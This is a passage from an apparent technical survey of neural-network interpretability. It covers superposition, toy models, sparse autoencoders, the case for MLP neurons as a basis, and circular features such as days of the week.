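Mixed units alone don't show superposition, since a rotation is enough to separate the features in the size and danger layer. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition so as to exclude such cases. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Interference.** Each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other direction in the set.
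- **Recoverability.** A single decoder, which may be nonlinear, recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance.

They score the recovery of feature $i$ by

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}[x_i]}$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Size and danger don't meet the interference condition, because their directions are at right angles.

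The definition still includes some overlaps that a linear readout can remove, such as the one between the earlier axes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). In their 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires the directions to be linearly dependent. The counting argument concerns this case. Shi and colleagues propose the *packing degree*, which is the largest number of features that meet both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. Features at right angles cannot have a packing degree above 1.

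### Three features in a plane

The smallest symmetrical example has three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. We read each feature with a dot product, as before, and then apply ReLU.

| Feature values | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
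| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative and ReLU removes all of it. With two, ReLU still leaves the right features active, but at half their true strength. With three, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no active features.

A better decoder can handle two active features. If we know that no feature is negative and at least one is zero, we can subtract the smallest reading from all three and divide by 1.5. This turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0), the correct answer. No decoder can recover three equally active features, because the information is gone.

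This arrangement therefore works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually zero. Suppose there are three features, each active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Of the inputs with any active feature, only about 1% have more than one. If each feature is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

Sparsity helps a nonlinear decoder much more than a linear one. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a single dimension, where the activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$ and each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Reading $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ fails only when both are active, and gives

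$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

or 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. The best linear readout scores 0.5 however rare the features are, because half the variance of $h$ always comes from the other feature. A mediocre score on a linear probe is therefore compatible with a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly.

### How many directions fit

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ greater than $d$, the *Welch bound* gives the smallest that the largest overlap can be:

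$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The bound doesn't guarantee that an arrangement with overlaps this small exists.

Random directions do provide a guarantee. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build vectors whose entries are $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random. The chance that two of them overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Since $n$ vectors form about $n^2/2$ pairs, a set in which no pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ must exist for any

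$$n \leq e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ with overlaps of at most 0.2.

These huge numbers are a bit misleading because interference adds up when several features are active. If $k$ features are active with values of at most 1, the interference with any reading can reach $k\mu$. With 28,000 directions and five active features, it stays below 0.5. Keeping the same limit with ten active features requires halving $\mu$ to 0.05. The formula then guarantees only 13 directions, although we could have 4,096 at right angles. Guaranteeing 28,000 directions at this smaller $\mu$ takes 16,384 dimensions.

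Garg and colleagues prove that, however the feature directions are chosen, any linear readout that works for every combination of $k$ active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector need a number that grows roughly in proportion to $k$, but a single layer of a network can't do this search. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each linear readout doesn't help much in the worst case. On average, interference is milder because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

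They also show that feature directions don't need to be nearly orthogonal to one another. The directions could all share a large common component, making them almost parallel, as long as the reading vectors are orthogonal to that component. Each reading vector does need to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. We therefore can't infer the amount of interference in a network from the angles between its feature directions, unless the directions and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1.

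### The toy models of 2022

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to studies of word vectors from 2016 and 2018. Elhage and colleagues then demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their main model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

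Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network did not represent more features than dimensions at any sparsity.

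The loss explains the difference. When only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1, the error on another feature $j$ is

$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps cause no error here because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so opposite directions work well. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31, and the network learns a negative offset $b_j$ to suppress it. Without ReLU, negative overlaps cause as much error as positive ones, and representing an extra feature is never worth the interference.

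Elhage and colleagues also trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they divided its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all the features, including itself, onto its direction. For three features of equal length at 120 degrees to each other, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The features clustered at such fractions, including one half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons. The researchers suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

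The hidden layer of this model has no privileged basis. To study neurons, the researchers gave the hidden layer its own nonlinearity, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and trained models with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three more. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. In the sparsest models, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A nonlinearity can thus align features with a network's own axes, but enough sparsity prevents this. The modified model is rather artificial, because the hidden ReLU only makes its task harder.

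Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature, and found that sparse features shared neurons there too. Later work shows that such results are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a network by Braun and colleagues (2025) with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, because its error was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the network had this advantage only because the task accidentally mixed the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, it handled only half of the features, but when they penalised large errors more heavily, it spread its errors evenly over all 100. Whether neurons share computations can therefore depend on the loss as well as on sparsity.

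### Overlaps that help

The main toy models treat features as independent, which makes overlap a cost. Real features are often correlated, and Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can then be useful. In the 2022 model, the estimate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

The sum is the interference. If the features contributing to it tend to occur together with feature $i$, the interference pushes the estimate in the right direction.

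The three directions at 120 degrees can illustrate the extreme case. Let the features be the shares of plants, meat and insects in an animal's diet. An animal with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has readings of 0.25, −0.05 and −0.2. Multiplying each reading by two thirds and adding one third recovers the original shares. This linear readout works for every diet because the shares always add up to 1, so the three features vary in only two independent ways. Step 1 of the counting argument thus depends on the unstated assumption that the features can vary freely.

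Prieto and colleagues distinguish *linear superposition*, in which a linear decoder can recover a feature despite the overlaps between features, from *non-linear superposition*, in which only a non-linear decoder can. To see which occurs with realistic correlations, they trained the 2022 model on text from Wikipedia. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage.

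The word *December* helped the network reconstruct *Christmas* because the two often occur together. The months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98 even though none of them were orthogonal. For *Beatles* and the surnames of the band's members, the network scored above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input, because it was reconstructing these words largely from their context. ReLU with a negative offset suppressed false positives in similar passages that lacked the word.

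In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. That is nearly six words per dimension, though the threshold was a lenient $R^2$ of 0.5.

Helpful overlaps were most prominent when the network had few dimensions or when training used *weight decay*, which keeps weights small. Filtering out interference requires a direction of roughly length 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. If the network exploits correlations instead, this total can be only about the number of dimensions.

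Overlap between related features complicates the search for named axes. Forcing *December* and *Christmas* onto perpendicular axes would make each axis match its name more closely, but it would remove an overlap that the network uses. With the overlap in place, adding the *December* direction to an activation vector would also raise the reading for *Christmas*.

### Evidence from large models

Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual argument for it is that language involves far more concepts than the few thousand dimensions of a typical layer. But many concepts can be combinations of a smaller number of features. A network with 30 dimensions could represent 30 yes/no features at right angles, and those features have over a billion combinations. We therefore can't infer how many features a model has from the number of things it can talk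 about.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) avoids the problem by counting tokens. A language model has an output vector for each of more than 50,000 tokens, in at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, the paper finds that nearly all of these vectors have substantial length and that they overlap about as much as its theory predicts. The theory also predicts that error is inversely proportional to width, because the average squared overlap of random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/d$. The models roughly fit this, with error falling as width to the power of −0.91.

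The output vectors must be linearly dependent, since there are more of them than dimensions, but each token need not be a separate feature. We could place 50,000 output vectors around a circle in two dimensions, and each token would get the highest score when the context vector pointed exactly in the direction of that token's vector. The vector for *cats* might also be a combination of features for cats and for plurals. Liu, Liu and Gore measured only the output vectors, while the question for interpretability mostly concerns the intermediate layers.

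Evidence from those layers suggests superposition but doesn't establish it. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) of neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases but also to many unrelated ones. For one phrase, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the others. This is what we'd expect if features share neurons, but the researchers didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats nearly orthogonal directions in trained models as the sign of superposition, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

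The largest feature counts come from sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. About 65% of the directions were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, so the features seem sparse enough for superposition. But the researchers chose the number of directions, and also trained versions with 1 million and 4 million. These figures count learned directions, many of which may describe overlapping properties.

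There may still be a right number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It proves that any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. For example, a vocabulary with a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" is efficient for describing that scene but inefficient for describing a tree on its own.

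To test the theory, they trained autoencoders of many sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in lists of 4,096 had matches in all five larger lists, up to 131,072. This is evidence that some features are not just artefacts of the list's length. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900, and text embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, so this result alone doesn't show that stable features outnumber dimensions. A direct test would count the features a decoder can recover per dimension, but Shi and colleagues found no such count for a trained language model.

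Interference matters even to someone who needs only twenty named axes. Twenty directions easily fit at right angles to each other in 4,096 dimensions, but each would still overlap with unnamed features. If 300 of those features are active with a value of 1 and their overlaps are random, the typical error in a reading is $\sqrt{300/4096}$, or about 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 would then produce false alarms on about 3% of the inputs that lack the named feature. For a feature that occurs once in a thousand inputs, false alarms would outnumber real detections by about thirty to one. A probe fitted to data could do better by reducing its overlap with the most common sources of interference.

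## Learned feature dictionaries compared with axes

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be axes of the space, but researchers can still list them. A *feature dictionary* is a learned list of directions, usually with more entries than the layer has dimensions. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. If each entry matched one concept, the dictionary would provide named measurements even when features outnumber axes.

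### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds the activation vectors of a larger one. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it works in two steps:

1. The *encoder* turns the activation vector $x$ into a *sparse code*, a long list of numbers $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that are mostly zero. Each entry $i$ has its own reading vector $e_i$ and offset $b_i$:

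$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

2. The *decoder* adds up the entries' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its number in the code, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these vectors and offsets to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the code to zero. It includes the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the codes tiny and the directions long.

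The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose $x$ contains a single feature with value $v$, and the dictionary has an entry of length one in exactly the right direction. The loss is $(v - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = v - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of value 1 gets a code of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets a code of zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives shorter codes but worsens the reconstruction and loses more weak features.

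No labels enter the training. People, or language models, name the entries afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

### A wider space with its own axes

The plane from the toy models has three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Here they serve as both the reading vectors and the dictionary's directions, with no offsets. As before, the vector (1, 0) activates only the first entry, so its code is (1, 0, 0), and the decoder turns this code back into (1, 0).

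The plane is still two-dimensional, and its three directions still overlap. The encoder maps each point of the plane to a point in a separate three-dimensional space, where each dictionary entry has its own axis. These are the axes that people can name one by one.

The wider space contains no new information, and the encoder's outputs cover only a thin, folded surface in it. This matters when someone changes a code by hand. If we raise the second entry of (1, 0, 0) to 1, the decoder turns the new code, (1, 1, 0), into (0.5, 0.87), and encoding that vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). We tried to change only the second named coordinate, but the first also fell to 0.5 because the directions overlap. The effect is usually much smaller in thousands of dimensions, but separate axes in the wider space don't guarantee separate effects in the original one.

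### Dictionaries for language models in 2023 and 2024

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and they concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its entries responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

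To see whether such entries are typical, one of the researchers rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to track one thing until their weaker responses are checked. On a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for dictionary entries and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not guess what the typical neuron represented. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and one very small model.

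Dictionary entries can be readable without revealing much about the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this by shuffling the weights of their trained model. The shuffled model's dictionary had many entries for single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

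More evidence came from the network's output, which the autoencoder is not trained on. Removing the Arabic entry made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. In a broader test, a language model was given only information about when an entry is active and had to identify which tokens that entry makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

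Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method up to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries with up to 34 million entries. One entry responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the autoencoder's training data was all text. When the entries they examined were strongly active, the input nearly always fitted the entry's description. They found it harder to measure the reverse, whether an entry is active every time its concept comes up. An axis meant to measure a concept needs to pass both tests.

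### What people see in two vision networks

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons and dictionary entries in a much larger test with people. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionaries came from *non-negative matrix factorisation*, an older method that also writes each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, but allows no negative numbers in the codes or the directions. The results are therefore about dictionaries in general and not directly about sparse autoencoders.

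For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten entries for its layer from those images. They then picked the entry that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or the entry, nine that did not, and two new images. They chose which new image belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

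The first experiment had a flaw. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the others all show dogs, anyone can answer correctly by matching the animals, even if the network responds to something more specific, such as scales. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or closely related categories, which they consider only a partial fix.

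| Experiment | Contrast images matched by category | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary entries scored higher than neurons in every comparison, and the gap in ResNet50 grew when categories were matched. Scores for dictionary entries also rose with depth in both networks. However, neurons also scored well, and the gap of 4 to 9 points is much smaller than the one in the 2023 ratings, perhaps partly because this test used only strongly activating images.

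Colin and colleagues also measured how closely the dictionary entries line up with single neurons. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ neurons, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is its length. The score is 1 for a direction along one neuron's axis and 0 for one spread evenly over all the neurons. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over 86 would score 0.45. So the typical entry is far from any single neuron in both networks, and the difference between the networks is modest.

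The researchers interpret the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. They may be right, but the score depends on the axes, so it can't establish this. For example, the size direction (0.8, 0.6) in the two-unit animal layer scores only 0.03, even though that layer has no superposition. Their practical warning is sound whether or not ResNet50 has more superposition, because the two networks were about equally interpretable when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 led by 85.1% to 81.5% when judged by dictionary entries.

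### One description among many

A dictionary's entries depend on choices that the researcher makes, such as the number of entries. They shouldn't depend much on these choices if the dictionary recovers the features that the network uses. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 entries has one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries has three. One responds more to letters, one responds more to digits, and the third responds to base64 strings that decode to readable text. In a still larger dictionary, more than a hundred entries respond mainly to the word *the* in different contexts. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

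As an explanation, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a short dictionary summarizes the set with one entry per cluster. If they are right, dictionaries of different lengths describe the same features at different levels of detail. The third base64 entry supports this view because it revealed a real distinction that nobody had been looking for.

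In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned dictionaries provide a single correct set of features. When they moved entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one, some could replace existing entries, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it broke an entry for Einstein down into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, large ones contain entries that can be broken down further, and no size in between is obviously right.

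A related problem, *feature absorption*, follows from the loss itself. Suppose a network represents "animal" with a direction $a$ and "dog" with a direction $d$, both of length one and at right angles. Every dog is an animal, so a dog has the vector $a + d$, while a cat has just $a$. Compare two dictionaries:

| Dictionary entries | Code for a cat | Code for a dog | Activity penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
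| $a$ and $d$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2λ |
| $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favors it. Its first entry looks like an entry for animals but does not activate for dogs. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *A is for Absorption* and found it in entries for the first letters of words. An entry can seem to detect words that begin with a certain letter but miss some of them because a more specific entry activates instead. Someone who named the entry from its top examples would not notice the missing words. Neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty depends on what the network does with $a$ and $d$, so training can favor the wrong description even when reconstruction is perfect.

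A learned dictionary also depends on the random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their transformer from different seeds and learned a dictionary for each. The median entry in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This comparison doesn't separate differences between the dictionaries from differences between the transformers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only around 30% of the entries recurred across seeds.

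Peng and colleagues did find stable features in text-embedding models, but those features came from a list of only 4,096, and a list that short may contain mostly common features that any run will find. A reasonable guess is that dictionaries have a stable core plus a large remainder that varies from run to run. If so, an entry that recurs across several runs deserves more trust than one that appears once.

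Newer training methods address some of these problems. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest must reconstruct each vector on its own. If the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" entry, that entry must be active for dogs too, so absorption no longer lowers the training loss. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced the same year, keep each direction close to an average of real activation vectors, so repeated runs produce more similar dictionaries. However, that similarity could come from the constraint rather than from the network.

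Finally, even taken together, a dictionary's entries leave part of each activation vector unexplained, whether or not their names are right. The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. Researchers can also measure the gap by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. In the one-layer model, the 4,096 entries preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. A dictionary with 32 times as many entries preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features that each add little, so the last few percent could require a very large number of entries.

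### Entries that people choose

Dictionaries are hard to judge because nobody knows the true features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore build a second dictionary from labels, the *supervised dictionary*, and use it as a benchmark. Their task is for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first. The supervised dictionary has an entry for each value of each attribute, so every entry has a name from the start.

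They compared this with sparse autoencoders in three tests:

- **Reconstruction.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructed part to see whether it then failed.
- **Control.** They tried to change one attribute, such as Mary to another name, by swapping as few entries as possible. They chose the entries separately for each sentence and ignored what the entries seemed to mean, so a dictionary could do well even if its concepts were not the ones on their list.
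- **Interpretation.** They checked whether each entry is active for the sentences with some particular property and inactive for the others.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. This supports named directions, since a few attributes chosen by people were enough to describe and steer the relevant activations on this task. The autoencoders partly matched this result. They also learned entries that people could interpret in terms of the task, but they were worse at control than the supervised dictionary. An autoencoder trained on sentences from the task needed to change fewer entries than one trained on general web text.

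Two failures help explain the gap. In *feature occlusion*, the autoencoder learns only the stronger of two concepts, even if the other is only slightly weaker and also matters to the model's answer. In *over-splitting*, it splits a concept with two values, such as which name comes first, into many entries with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both failures in toy models, so they are probably not limited to these sentences.

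The comparison favours the supervised dictionary in one respect, because people picked attributes they already knew were sufficient for the task. No such list exists for ordinary text, which is why researchers use learned dictionaries.

### The case for returning to MLP neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too early on neurons, meaning the hidden units of MLP layers. Their argument does not cover the coordinates of the residual stream, which de Varda and colleagues found to be only slightly better than random axes.

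An MLP layer has much the same form as a sparse autoencoder. Each neuron reads from the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors a layer can add outnumber the dimensions, as the entries in a learned dictionary do. Using the neurons as the dictionary leaves no reconstruction error and requires no second training run whose seed could change the entries.

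Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons that model needs to make verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents *are*"). They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice of verb, left the most influential ones unchanged, and set the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's bias toward the correct verb, and setting just those neurons to their averages removed it. Circuits built from dictionary entries needed at least as many components to reach the same accuracy.

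Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries, partly because researchers tested the MLP's output, which is back in the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits in that output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits of hidden neurons. We would expect this from the rotation argument, since it gives only the hidden neurons a clearly privileged basis.

Sparse circuits don't necessarily have parts that are easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital, as expected from the group's label, but changing the "state" group did not change the top answer.

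Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and looked for neurons that were influential together unusually often. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow the article *an* with a word that starts with a vowel. On most prompts ending in *an*, the researchers could switch off nearly all of the other 86,000 neurons in those layers with little effect on the prediction, if they also kept four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts. Removing all six neurons changed the prediction drastically, but removing any one made almost no difference, so this clearly named behaviour belongs to the group and no single neuron is its axis.

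Such groups cover only part of what the model does. On new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer 10.3% of the time, compared with 3% for random groups. The real share could be higher, since the search examined only the last token of each prompt and may have missed many groups. Most of the groups it found have fairly narrow functions, such as completing a common phrase or making one token less likely.

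Cammarata makes the boldest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, estimating that about 90% of neuron poles in a 32-billion-parameter model have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In this account, most apparent mixtures are extensions of a single theme. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

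Better tools and larger models seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 90% and the median score of 0 in 2023. Much of the disagreement is about weak activations, which Bricken and colleagues deliberately included. Cammarata concentrates on strong ones and acknowledges that the estimate depends on this choice and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defends the focus on strong activations, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

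That figure depends on the model and on how one counts. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. If that expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear name, nobody could read a list that long for each token.

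Whether a neuron has one job also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. "Makes 'John' more likely" is a good name for what the neuron does, but its activation doesn't measure any one quality of the text. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

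Neurons have limited use as ready-made measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For someone who already knows which concept to measure and has labels for it, fitting a direction will usually work better than looking for a neuron.

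## Features that do not fit on a single axis

Neurons, dictionary entries and probe directions all measure a feature with a single number. That works for size, since an animal can be larger or smaller. It works less well for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle and an axis has two ends.

### The week as a circle

Number the days from Monday (*k* = 0) to Sunday (*k* = 6), and place day *k* at

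$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate measures something like closeness to Monday, so it is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. If we turn the axes by a seventh of a circle, it measures closeness to Tuesday instead. The points vary equally in every direction, so PCA has no reason to prefer one rotation over another, and neither do we. We can name the plane "day of the week", but neither axis has a natural name. (The symmetry-based definition of disentanglement allows for this by giving each cycle a block of two axes.)

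Each day still has its own direction. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Mondays. A dictionary could therefore have seven entries, one per day, but a list alone leaves out the order of the days, which is necessary for calendar arithmetic. Going forward two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle, about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. Calculating the result takes both coordinates, because a first coordinate of 0.62 could belong to Tuesday or Sunday, and two days later the first coordinate would be −0.90 (Thursday) or 0.62 (Tuesday), respectively.

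### Irreducible features

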